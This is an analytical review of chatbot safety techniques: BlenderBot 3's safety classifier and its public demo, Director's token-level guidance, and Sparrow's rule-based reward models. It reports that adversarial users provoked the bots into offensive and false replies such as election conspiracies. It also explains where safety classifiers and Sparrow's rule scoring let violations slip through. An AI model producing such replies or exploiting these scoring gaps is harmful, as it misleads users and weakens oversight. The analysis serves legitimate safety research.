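| With Bot-Adversarial Dialogue added | Not tested | 94.4 |

The evidence favours the separate classifier, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. The best separate classifier beat the baked-in models by 16 to 19 points, but part of that gap comes from its better training data. With the same classifier in both roles, running it separately gained 11.6 points in one case and 5.6 in the other, the latter a difference of only ten replies. The 94.4% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the classifier's training data and the test conversations came from the same exercise.

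The best classifier triggered a change of subject in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary conversation, and people showed no significant preference for the bot without it (53% to 47%). A stricter system that also avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex raised the share of acceptable replies to 96.6%, but changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary replies. The researchers preferred to deploy the safety classifier without this topic filter.

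According to the technical report, the released version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use Director, which scores every next token with a classifier head. Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, gives the impression that it did, because it states that Meta combined SeeKeR with Director. The public bot's results are therefore evidence about checking finished replies, not about token-level guidance.

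### Tests before the launch

Shuster, Xu and colleagues repeated the crowdworker test from the SeeKeR study, again with 100 conversations and about 800 rated replies for each model. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Consistent | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 87.0 | 14.7 | 5.1 | 93.9 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 83.0 | 22.9 | 3.1 | 92.5 |
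| SeeKeR | 77.5 | 41.0 | 3.8 | 84.0 |
| BlenderBot 3 (3 billion parameters) | 80.6 | 46.3 | 3.3 | 89.0 |
| BlenderBot 3 (175 billion) | 85.8 | 46.4 | 2.1 | 88.1 |

The two versions of BlenderBot 3 are almost equally knowledgeable, although one is nearly 60 times as large as the other. Here the search and the training for each step seem to have mattered more than size. The first BlenderBot's individual replies were the most engaging, but they rarely stated facts.

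SeeKeR has a higher error rate than BlenderBot 2 in this table but a slightly lower one in its own paper, so these small percentages vary a good deal between rounds of testing. The largest BlenderBot 3 had the lowest rate, but the difference from BlenderBot 2 wasn't statistically significant. Meta AI announced that the new bot was factually incorrect "47 percent less of the time", but a fall from 3.1% to 2.1% is a reduction of about a third. Meta AI may have divided the difference by 2.1 instead of 3.1, which gives about 48%.

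In a second test, crowdworkers asked the bot for help with tasks they chose from a list of about 1,000, all of which called for information from the internet. They rated 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 49.3% for SeeKeR and 33.2% for BlenderBot 2. BlenderBot 3 had an advantage because Meta had trained it on conversations collected in the same way. The crowdworkers blamed the search query for bad replies in 7.5% of BlenderBot 3's replies, the use of the results in 11.6%, and the final wording in 8.2%. They can't have judged this very reliably, because they also blamed the search query for 11.9% of BlenderBot 1's replies, and BlenderBot 1 doesn't search.

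The most informative test of search compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that didn't search, on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answer more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but truer in only 51%. InstructGPT often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic, which is uninformative but not false. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from its search results, even when they were wrong or out of date.

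The researchers tested the models for toxicity without the safety layer. They sent four kinds of messages and measured the share of replies flagged by a classifier, a word list or Perspective API. For the largest BlenderBot 3, this was 1.1% after safe messages but 27.8% after messages designed to provoke toxicity. After the provocative messages, it was 21.7% for the small version and 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. Another test used hateful statements about social groups. A classifier flagged 42.6% of the large model's replies as offensive, compared with 13.9% of the small one's and 6.5% of the first BlenderBot's. The large model had fewer replies flagged than the others in friendly conversation but more in hostile conversation, where the safety layer has the most replies to block.

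The report leaves BlenderBot 2 out of this comparison because of its baked-in safety. ParlAI reports a 5.0% rate for BlenderBot 2 on what appears to be the same provocation test. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, since the first BlenderBot scored 23.3% in one and 16.1% in the other. But the gap between 5.0% and 27.8% is too large to ignore, and Meta AI still described the new model without its safeguards as level with BlenderBot 2.

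The bias test inserted pairs of terms, such as the names of two religions, into identical sentences and checked whether the model assigned significantly higher probability to one set of sentences than to the other. It did for 74% of pairs, compared with 73% for OPT-175B, so dialogue training hardly changed the bias learned in pretraining. In conversations with the public, 0.52% of the large model's words were female-gendered and 0.41% were male-gendered, a more even balance than the small model's 0.14% and 0.33%.

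### The public demo

Meta opened the demo to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users in a small earlier trial had flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. After a few days of public use, Meta AI reported 70,000 conversations and a flagging rate of 0.11%.

By then, Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) had reported that the bot claimed Donald Trump won the 2020 election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. In an exchange described in Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*, a tester pointed out one of these theories, and the bot responded by asking whether Ashkenazi Jews are more intelligent than average. When the BBC asked about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the bot answered, "His company exploits people for money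 and he doesnt care." Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) relays the BBC's explanation that the bot may have picked up such opinions through search.

Gruber (2022) quotes an exchange in which the news site Insider asked the bot who the president was. It named Trump and said he had been elected in 2016. Asked about Joe Biden, it said he had run in 2020 and lost. The bot could easily have copied the first answer from a page written before Biden took office. An outdated page can't explain the second answer, because no accurate page of any age says that Biden lost that election. Gruber got a similar answer when he asked who had won in 2020: "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud."

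The safety layer was poorly suited to stopping such answers, because they contain no insults or threats and Meta had trained the classifier on abuse rather than falsehood. The topic filter from 2020 recognised politics well (F1 of 88), but the report lists no check for politics among BlenderBot 3's safeguards. Users had not taught the bot these claims in the way they corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* notes that BlenderBot 3 was a static model that didn't learn from its users in real time. The claims must have come from its training, from search results, or from something the user had just written.

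Meta kept the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that public demos were necessary to build robust systems.

### What 353,000 conversations showed

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, collected over 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. They analysed 227,637 of these, from the launch to mid-November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of messages.

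| Measure | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bot messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 1.1 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| User messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 10.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 |

Crowdworkers found about 11 times as many inappropriate bot messages as users had flagged. If their sample was representative, the bot sent about 30,000 such messages in this period, all of which had got past the safety layer. Users flagged messages at the same rate in adversarial conversations, although the crowdworkers' rate was four times as high there. People who provoke a chatbot have little reason to report it when they succeed. The flags users did give were also unreliable, because crowdworkers rated as good 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. The low percentages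 that Meta published in August 2022 were therefore a poor measure of safety.

The press coverage may have made the conversations more hostile. In the small trial before launch, users were much less adversarial, triggered the classifier less often, and talked less about divisive politics and Meta.

The original classifier had an F1 of 51.4 on messages from the demo, compared with 80 to 94 on the older test sets. The researchers note that this comparison is unfair to the classifier because it had been running during the demo, so any unsafe bot message that reached a user was one it had missed. Retraining on labelled messages from the demo raised the demo score to 98.4. The researchers describe performance on the older public datasets as unaffected, but F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on one of them, which consists of messages written to fool a classifier.

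In the same study, the researchers returned to baked-in safety by training versions of the small model to give a fixed reply about sensitive subjects wherever the original bot had written something unsafe. In the most adversarial conversations, this raised the share of safe replies from 64.2% to 99.4%. But the model also gave the fixed reply in harmless conversations, and the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good dropped from 83.3% to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the reply's wording, made it mention the topic, and added examples that trained the model not to give such a reply when the conversation was safe. With these changes, the share of good replies rose to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were still safe.

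These results suggest that baked-in safety failed in 2020 more because of the training examples than because of the idea itself. However, the safety figures come from the same retrained classifier that the researchers used to find unsafe replies for training. An unsafe reply that it mislabels as safe would therefore count as a success in both training and evaluation. Meta kept the separate classifier in the public demo of BlenderBot 3x, the improved large model.

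## Director: a classifier head that scores every next token

LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 run their safety classifiers on finished replies. Director, a 2022 design from Meta AI, Mila and McGill University, scores every possible next token while the model is writing, so it can make an insult unlikely before it appears. Earlier methods did this with a separate classifier or a second language model, and most were slow. Director gets the scores from the language model itself. Its developers tested it on a chatbot that couldn't search, and researchers in another Meta study then added it to chatbots with search.

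### From Bayes' rule to a score for each token

Let x be the conversation, y_<t the tokens written so far, and s the statement "the finished reply will be safe". A language model gives p(y_t | y_<t, x), the probability of each next token. The developer wants the probability of that token given that the reply turns out safe. Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, gives

p(y_t | y_<t, x, s) = p(y_t | y_<t, x) · p(s | y_≤t, x) / p(s | y_<t, x)

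The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so each token's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply is to end up safe if that token comes next. The system can therefore leave out the denominator and rescale these products to add up to 1.

If those estimates were exact, this procedure would produce the same replies, in the same proportions, as writing complete drafts until one is safe. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that the drafting method can be very inefficient. If one draft in 100 is safe, it takes 100 attempts on average, whereas token-level guidance writes a single reply. Real classifiers' estimates are inexact, so some unsafe replies still get through.

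Guiding a reply with an ordinary classifier takes a lot of computation. The classifier scores one text at a time, so the system would have to append each token in the vocabulary to the unfinished reply and run the classifier on every version. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) note in *GeDi* that a typical vocabulary has more than 20,000 tokens, so choosing one token would take more than 20,000 runs.

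### Four ways to make it affordable

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) presents PPLM, a method that changes the language model's internal state rather than scoring candidate tokens individually. PPLM attaches a tiny classifier to this state, which holds the model's record of the text so far. Before each token, it works out which small changes to the state would make the desired label more likely and applies them, usually three to ten times. The model then predicts the next token from the altered state. These changes alone soon lead to unrealistic text, so PPLM also penalises large departures from the model's original predictions and mixes some of the original probabilities back in.

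*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applied PPLM to a dialogue model, using classifiers whose training sentences didn't have to come from conversations. Such classifiers take little compute to train, but PPLM is slow because it repeatedly changes the model's internal state. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, compared with 0.060 seconds for the same model without guidance.

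GeDi uses a second, smaller language model trained to write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. A language model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one run, so two runs, one in each mode, are enough to score every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is equally likely in both modes, and a token has a probability of 0.01 in the non-toxic mode and 0.04 in the toxic one. In the simplest version of the method, its safety score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as the unguided model.

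Human raters scored 100 GeDi samples for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The samples averaged 1.17, compared with 1.45 for unguided text, and the language was no worse. An early version of GeDi sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. The guide could not confidently rate a text as non-toxic until the text had ended, so stopping early was the surest way to get a good score. Krause and colleagues fixed this by setting the guide to rate text as probably non-toxic from the start.

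FUDGE trains an ordinary classifier on unfinished text. Yang and Klein cut each labelled example after every token and gave each fragment the label of the whole. A harmless opening that sometimes leads to abuse therefore appears with both labels, and the classifier learns how often each ending follows. Yang and Klein showed the benefit on rhyming couplets. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After the seventh, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme in the right place. To limit computation, Yang and Klein score only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

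PACER reduces the classifier's work further by scoring only the ten most probable tokens, and only at some steps. It then reranks the complete replies. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Am I Me or You?* for chatbots in a fantasy game that tended to slip out of character. Guidance at 5% of the steps took 1.2 times as long as no guidance, while guidance at every step took 11.5 times as long. But guidance at 5% of the steps added little to reranking. The classifier rated 88.4% of unguided replies as being in character, 93.0% with reranking only, 93.3% with guidance at 5% of the steps as well, and 96.3% with guidance at every step.

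### One core, two heads

Most of a language model is a core that turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. A small output layer, the language model head, turns this list into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Director adds a second output layer of the same size, the classifier head. For each word, it estimates the probability that the text is acceptable if that word comes next. These probabilities needn't add up to 1, because many words may be acceptable at once.

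Director avoids the 20,000 runs because its classifier head has separate weights for each word, so it can score every candidate at once without feeding any of them into the network. The core has already done nearly all the computation to predict the next word. LaMDA also writes and rates with one network, but it can only rate a finished draft.

Arora and colleagues train both heads together by minimising

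L = L_LM + γ_train · L_class

L_LM is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the word that came next, L_class is the penalty for predicting the wrong label, and γ_train sets the weight of L_class. Ordinary dialogue trains the language model head, text labelled as acceptable or unacceptable trains the classifier head, and both kinds of data change the shared core. Ordinary training can only teach a model to imitate its examples, so abusive text is useless or harmful there, but Director can learn from such text what to avoid.

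The labelled data came from the same three collections that Meta used for BlenderBot 3's safety layer. Most examples were single comments without a conversation, so Arora and colleagues used each one as both the message and the reply, which worked better than the other solutions they tried. The classifier head can't learn from such examples that "Yes, do it" is harmless after one message and dangerous after another.

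Also, each example has a label only for the word that occurred, so the scores for all the other words at that position receive no training. Arora and colleagues therefore tested a version that pushes those scores towards 0.5, the value for complete uncertainty.

### How the two probabilities combine

When Director writes a reply, it chooses each token according to

P(token) ∝ P_LM(token) · P_class(token)^γ

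The exponent γ controls the strength of the guidance, separately from the weight used in training. At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect, and at γ = 1 the formula is the one from Bayes' rule. Suppose a user has insulted the bot, the reply so far is "I think you're", and only three words can come next (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | P_LM | P_class | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
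| "pathetic" | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| "upset" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "right" | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

At γ = 1 the products are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum, 0.47, gives the probabilities in the table. The model would still write "pathetic" about one time in four, compared with about one time in a thousand at γ = 5.

A high γ also changes the balance between the two harmless words. The language model gives "upset" three times the probability of "right", and at γ = 5 the ratio rises to 5.4, although their safety scores differ by only 0.1. Strong guidance therefore pulls replies towards the wording that the classifier scores highest, even when the alternatives are acceptable. GeDi usually used an exponent of 30, which gives a word scored 0.9 a 34-fold advantage over one scored 0.8.

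Yang and Klein avoid strengthening their classifier this way because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues chose the exponent γ by experiment. Their best run for safety used γ = 5, while their best run for avoiding contradictions used γ = 1. Reply quality fell steadily as they raised γ in the safety tests.

### The safety test

Arora and colleagues started with a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model trained on Reddit discussions. They sent it toxic comments by Wikipedia users and had a safety classifier label the replies. To find out whether guidance worsened normal conversation, they also measured how much the model's replies overlapped with those of real people in harmless conversations.

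| System | Replies labelled safe (%) | Overlap with human replies (%) | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 60.7 | 15.9 | 0.228 |
| Reranker | 74.6 | 15.3 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 15.4 | 1.988 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 15.5 | 3.726 |
| Director | 90.3 | 15.6 | 0.316 |
| Director with a frozen core | 77.5 | 15.7 | 0.523 |
| Director with untrained scores pushed to 0.5 | 93.3 | 15.8 | 0.286 |

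Director cut the share of unsafe replies from 39.3% to 9.7%, while the overlap with human replies hardly changed. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter model, where the share of unsafe replies fell from 43.9% to 13.8%.

FUDGE's poor result is surprising because it is based on the same equation as Director. The exponent may explain much of the difference. Director led FUDGE by 27 points on the safety test, where Director used γ = 5, but by only 4 points on the contradiction test, where it used γ = 1. Arora and colleagues describe their version of FUDGE as multiplying the two probabilities and don't mention an exponent. However, they tuned "mixing weights" for several methods, so FUDGE may have had a similar adjustment. Running Director at γ = 1 on the safety test would show how much the design itself contributes.

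The speed comparison also puts PACER at an unnecessary disadvantage. PACER was slower than FUDGE here, although Arora and colleagues introduce it as a faster variant. They appear to have run it at every step, which is the slow setting in the PACER paper. Director took 39% longer than the unguided model on this test and 3% less time on the contradiction test. The version with a frozen core does the same computation per token as ordinary Director but took much longer, so differences of this size probably come from reply length or chance. FUDGE and PACER were about 9 to 39 times slower than the unguided model, which is too large a gap for reply length or chance to explain.

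Freezing the core means training the language model first and then training only the classifier head. This adds the safeguard without altering the model's own predictions, but it raised the share of safe replies by 17 percentage points, compared with 30 for full training. Apparently, the information a model keeps for predicting the next word is not enough for such a simple classifier to recognise abuse reliably. Arora and colleagues suggest giving the classifier head extra layers, which improved it in early trials but took more memory and time.

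Director is faster than FUDGE and GeDi but less flexible. FUDGE and GeDi need only the next-token probabilities, so a developer can use the same guide with another language model that divides text into the same tokens. To get Director's full benefit, the developer has to retrain the language model itself, which made its ordinary predictions slightly worse in some of the experiments. Although the classifier is built into the model, anyone who runs the model can turn the safeguard off by setting γ to 0.

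### How far to trust the safety scores

The paper's main text calls the classifier that labelled the replies "independent". But the appendix states that the reranker used the same classifier, and that Director's classifier head was trained on the same safety data.

This arrangement favored the reranker, which chose the replies that scored highest on the same classifier later used to evaluate them. A quarter of its replies still failed. If it always picked the highest-scoring candidate, every candidate must have failed in those cases. This supports the main argument for token-level guidance, that reranking cannot help when none of the candidates is safe. However, the candidates came from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable texts at each step and tends to produce near-copies. A more varied set might have contained more safe replies.

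The shared data makes Director's score less convincing. If the labels missed certain kinds of abuse, the classifier head and the judge probably missed them too. Shuster and colleagues had already warned about this problem in the PACER study, where the classifier that guided the replies also scored them. In one comparison, the classifier rated 95.3% of PACER's replies as in character, against 95.2% for plain reranking, but human judges found that PACER mistook the character's identity in 4.1% of cases, against 2.2% for reranking.

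Arora and colleagues also asked people to judge 150 pairs of replies to toxic comments. The judges rated 107 of Director's replies (71%) as safe, compared with 54 of the unguided model's (36%). They preferred Director's reply in 67 pairs and the unguided model's in 17, with 66 ties. On the full test, the classifier had passed 90% of Director's replies and 61% of the unguided model's. The classifier was too lenient with both systems, but the improvement was at least as large when people judged the replies. The judges didn't compare Director with the reranker, FUDGE or PACER, so the only evidence that it beats those methods comes from the classifier.

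### Safe wording and true content

Some of Director's safe replies had little to do with the message. One commenter announced that he would stop editing Wikipedia and told an administrator that he didn't deserve the job. Director thanked him for an offer he hadn't made and declined it for lack of time and interest. It apologised for hurting the feelings of another user, who had sworn and demanded to be left alone, while the unguided model swore back at him. Arora and colleagues concede that Director's replies can be more generic and less relevant, but suggest that this may be a good strategy with abusive users. Their overlap measure couldn't detect the problem because it covered only harmless conversations.

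Favouring friendly wording can also affect what a reply claims. When one message insulted a man in obscene terms, Director replied, "No he isn't. I don't know why people say that. He's a nice guy." The reply is safe, but the model had no grounds for its claims about the man. A classifier trained on abuse scores the kinder statement higher whether or not it is true.

The contradiction test comes closer to measuring factual accuracy, though a consistent speaker can still be wrong. Its labelled data marked which replies contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The test's classifier rated 77.0% of the unguided model's replies as free of contradictions, compared with 87.0% with the reranker, 88.0% with FUDGE, 91.5% with PACER and 92.1% with Director. PACER's replies overlapped slightly more with human replies than Director's did, but PACER took about 40 times as long. Freezing the core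 lowered Director's score by less than a point, so contradictions seem easier than abuse to recognise from what the model already computes.

Director sometimes avoids contradictions by saying less. In one published conversation, someone mentions that the iPhone 4 was the best-selling iPhone of 2010. The unguided model replies that it was the 4S, and that the 5S was the largest seller at the time, but Apple released both phones after 2010. Director replies that the iPhone 4 was the one it had been thinking of and asks about hobbies, which avoids an error by adding no new information.

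In another experiment, software labelled repeated phrases automatically, and Director learned to avoid them. Given the headline "Canadian woman survives 3 days stranded in car on Iowa mud road", unguided GPT-2 copied it over and over, so its text stayed faithful to the headline. Director wrote a fluent new sentence in which the woman had been trapped on a Canadian highway and had died. The labels marked only repetition, so they did not train the classifier to penalise false statements.

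### Director on bots that search

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) tested Director on BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, the two search-enabled bots that preceded BlenderBot 3. In the same test used for BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers asked a bot for help with a task, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. They marked every reply as good or bad, and for each bad one they named the step at fault and supplied a better query, passage or reply.

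In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what is happening in F1, and the bot searches for "F1 metric" and explains a statistical measure. The corrected query, "Formula 1 news", shows that the fault was in the search and what the bot should have done, while a label of "bad" would show only that something went wrong. Xu and colleagues call such corrections module feedback. The bot then continued with the corrected query, so that one mistake wouldn't ruin the rest of the conversation.

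To combine the two kinds of feedback, the researchers trained Director's language model head on the corrections and its classifier head on the good and bad labels. The table below gives the results for SeeKeR in percent. The last three columns show the share of replies for which crowdworkers blamed each step.

| Version of SeeKeR | Good replies | Query at fault | Use of results at fault | Reply at fault |
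|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Reranking with good/bad labels | 53.7 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Director with good/bad labels | 55.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Module feedback | 56.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Module feedback and Director | 59.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 |

Director with only good and bad labels mainly reduced faults in the final reply and did little for the search queries or the use of results, while module feedback did the opposite. This makes sense, because choosing better words can't fix a reply when the search has returned pages about the wrong subject. Module feedback accounted for most of the total gain, raising the share of good replies by 7.4 points, and Director added another 2.4.

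Xu and colleagues tested for statistical significance only against the original SeeKeR, so it's unclear whether the last 2.4 points could be due to chance. Establishing a difference of that size would take about 3,200 rated replies per version if each reply counts as an independent trial, and the published results don't include the number for each version. A real effect is more plausible because Director also raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies, from 42.0% with module feedback to 47.0%.

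The improvement may not extend to new subjects. On tasks absent from the training data, the overlap with reference replies was 20.8% for the original SeeKeR and 20.9% for the version with module feedback and Director. Training on a second round of feedback raised it to 21.5%.

None of these figures measures safety. The crowdworkers marked whether a reply satisfied them, so a dangerous but helpful answer could count as good and a sensible refusal as bad. A false answer could also count as good, since a user who asked which small dogs are hypoallergenic might be satisfied with a wrong breed. The researchers report that even their best models still made factual errors. Neither these researchers nor Arora and colleagues tested a classifier head trained for safety on a bot that searches.

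The crowdworkers were also paid to help the bot with its tasks, unlike the public users who provoked BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues warn that people in a public deployment could teach a model misinformation or abuse through their feedback. In Director, each offensive reply that a hostile user marked as good would directly train the classifier head to favour that reply's wording.

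## Sparrow: reward models choose between searched and unsearched replies

BlenderBot 3 decides whether to search before it writes a reply. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022, first writes four replies without search and four based on search results, then uses two reward models to score all eight. One predicts which reply people would prefer, and the other estimates whether Sparrow has followed each of 23 written rules. Sparrow sends the reply with the best combined score and, if that reply used a search result, shows the source next to it.

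*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which was built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at the company, called Sparrow a proof of concept that wasn't ready for deployment. The results therefore come from paid participants and the researchers themselves, and there is no record of public use as there is for BlenderBot 3.

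### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two earlier systems used reward models to choose among answers with sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model types commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage, then writes its answer from the saved quotes. It learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The best version writes 64 answers and sends the one a reward model scores highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

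WebGPT also allowed a direct comparison between selecting answers with a reward model and training on its scores. Judges preferred the answer that the reward model ranked highest out of 64 over a single answer from the model trained only to imitate people in 68% of comparisons. With reinforcement learning on the same reward model, they preferred the trained model's answer in only 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then score what each attempt found.

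*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that follows each answer with a quotation from a web page. Unlike BlenderBot 3, GopherCite can't misquote a page, because its software allows only tokens that continue an exact quotation.

Human raters judged whether each answer was "plausible" (a reasonable, on-topic reply) and "supported" (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). GopherCite met both standards for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. When it declined to answer the one-third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

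An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite took the advertising claim about wings literally. DeepMind (2022) suggested that a conversational model could ask whether the user wanted the literal truth or what the advertisement claims. GopherCite could answer only single questions, and Sparrow extended its method to dialogue.

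### From one message to eight replies

Sparrow treats a conversation as a transcript whose turns are labelled User, Sparrow, Search Query or Search Results. To get a query, the software adds "Search Query:" to the transcript and lets the model continue. This lets Sparrow handle follow-up questions. In one published conversation, a user asks for the speed of light and then "How about in water?", and Sparrow finds the right figure.

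For each message, Sparrow first writes four replies without search. It then writes two search queries, and Google returns two results for each. The software cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters from each result, around the part that Google's snippet highlights. Sparrow writes one reply from each of the four fragments, and the reward models score all eight replies.

The reward models choose after Sparrow has generated all the replies, so if all four search fragments are useless, they can still pick an unsearched reply. The drawback is the computation needed to generate eight replies and two queries each time.

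Each reply can use only one fragment, so Sparrow can't combine sources or scroll down to check the context. When a user asked for Shakespeare's most performed play, it replied that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* had been staged 118 times. The website's count covered only a sample of 1,000 productions, but that detail wasn't in the fragment.

### What the reward models learned

To train the preference model, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. Most comparisons offered four, two with evidence and two without. The model scores each reply and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. For example, it predicts that a reply scoring 2 will beat one scoring 0.5 about 82% of the time.

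These choices also taught the model when a source is useful. Raters tended to pick a sourced reply to "What is the radius of Earth?" but not to "How are you?" The researchers added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to score irrelevant answers lower. They also trained it to predict whether raters would find a sourced reply supported and plausible. The model learned from about 73,000 comparisons, a third of them from GopherCite.

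The rule model learned from a different task, in which participants received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers collected 14,576 such conversations. The rule model takes a conversation followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Because the rule is part of the text, one model can score all 23 rules. It processes the conversation once and then only the short question for each rule.

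The model judges the whole conversation, not just the latest reply. After one reply breaks a rule, all eight candidates for the next reply could therefore score badly on that rule, and the score would hardly help to choose among them.

Separate rules have two advantages over a single safety label like LaMDA's. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule got it to do so more often than those who looked for harm in general, so researchers can direct participants to problems where data is lacking. Raters also agreed more when they judged specific harms (0.53) than when they judged "harm" (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

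Glaese and colleagues also trained a rule-by-rule model and a single safe/unsafe classifier on the same conversations. They measured how often each ranked a conversation with a violation above one without. The rule-by-rule model did so 85% of the time and the single classifier 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Some of the gain may come from a difference in design, because the rule-by-rule model answers a written question while the single classifier uses a small added output layer.

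### One trunk for several models

Chinchilla has 80 layers. For each of Sparrow's models, the researchers froze the first 64 layers and trained only the last 16, so the models can share one copy of the frozen layers. Reinforcement learning requires five models in memory at once: the chatbot, an unchanged copy of its starting point, two preference models and the rule model. Sharing reduces the total from 400 layers to 144.

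Freezing the core removed much of Director's benefit in the safety test, but Director had only a single output layer on top of the core. Sparrow's classifiers have 16 trainable layers for detecting whether a conversation breaks a rule.

### How one violation gets lost among 23 rules

Sparrow ranks its eight replies by

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (R₁ · R₂ · … · R_n)^(1/n)

P is the reply's preference score and A is the average preference score on a set of test examples. The first factor is therefore the estimated chance that people would prefer this reply to an average one. R_i is the estimated probability that Sparrow has followed rule i. The second factor is the geometric mean of these n probabilities, which is the nth root of their product.

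Suppose a user describes a rash and asks what it is. Reply A gives a confident diagnosis, which people like but which probably breaks the rule against medical advice. Reply B says less and recommends a doctor. Let A's preference score be 2 and B's 0.5, with an average of 0. The rule model gives reply A 0.2 for medical advice and 0.95 for every other rule, and gives reply B 0.95 throughout. (All these numbers are invented.)

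| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference factor | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Rule factor with 3 rules | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| **Score with 3 rules** | **0.50** | **0.59** |
| Rule factor with 23 rules | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| **Score with 23 rules** | **0.78** | **0.59** |

Reply B, the safer one, wins with three rules, but reply A, the diagnosis, wins easily with 23, even though the rule model gives it the same probability of breaking a rule. This happens because taking the 23rd root moves even a very low probability much closer to 1. With 23 rules, reply B would win only if the rule model put the probability that reply A follows the medical rule below about 3 in 10,000.

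A safety threshold like LaMDA's could have blocked reply A. Sparrow could get a similar result by using only the lowest rule score. Reply A would then score 0.18 and reply B 0.59, regardless of the number of rules. When comparing classifiers, Glaese and colleagues similarly take the highest violation probability across all the rules. But with this method, a false alarm on any one of 23 rules would give a good reply a low score, whereas the geometric mean is less affected by isolated mistakes.

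Because the scores are separate, developers can at least revise the choice without collecting new data, by giving the medical rule more weight or its own threshold.

### Training on the scores

The same reward models also train Sparrow to write better replies in the first place. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which Chinchilla imitated replies that raters had preferred or had found free of violations. Reinforcement learning followed. In each round, Sparrow writes one message and receives a reward for it:

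reward = preference + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The software rescales the preference and rule scores before adding them, so neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because training could otherwise make it repeat a single high-scoring reply.

Some of Sparrow's training conversations begin with questions from Reddit, and others with dialogues between people and earlier versions of Sparrow, cut off at a random point. Chinchilla also generates hostile questions from prompts such as a request for a list of "medical" or "legal" questions to ask an AI. Sparrow then continues the conversations by generating both sides, up to 12 messages.

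The rules apply only to what Sparrow writes in its own role. Its search queries are scored only by the preference model, before the results arrive. Training therefore doesn't directly penalise Sparrow for searching for proof of a stereotype.

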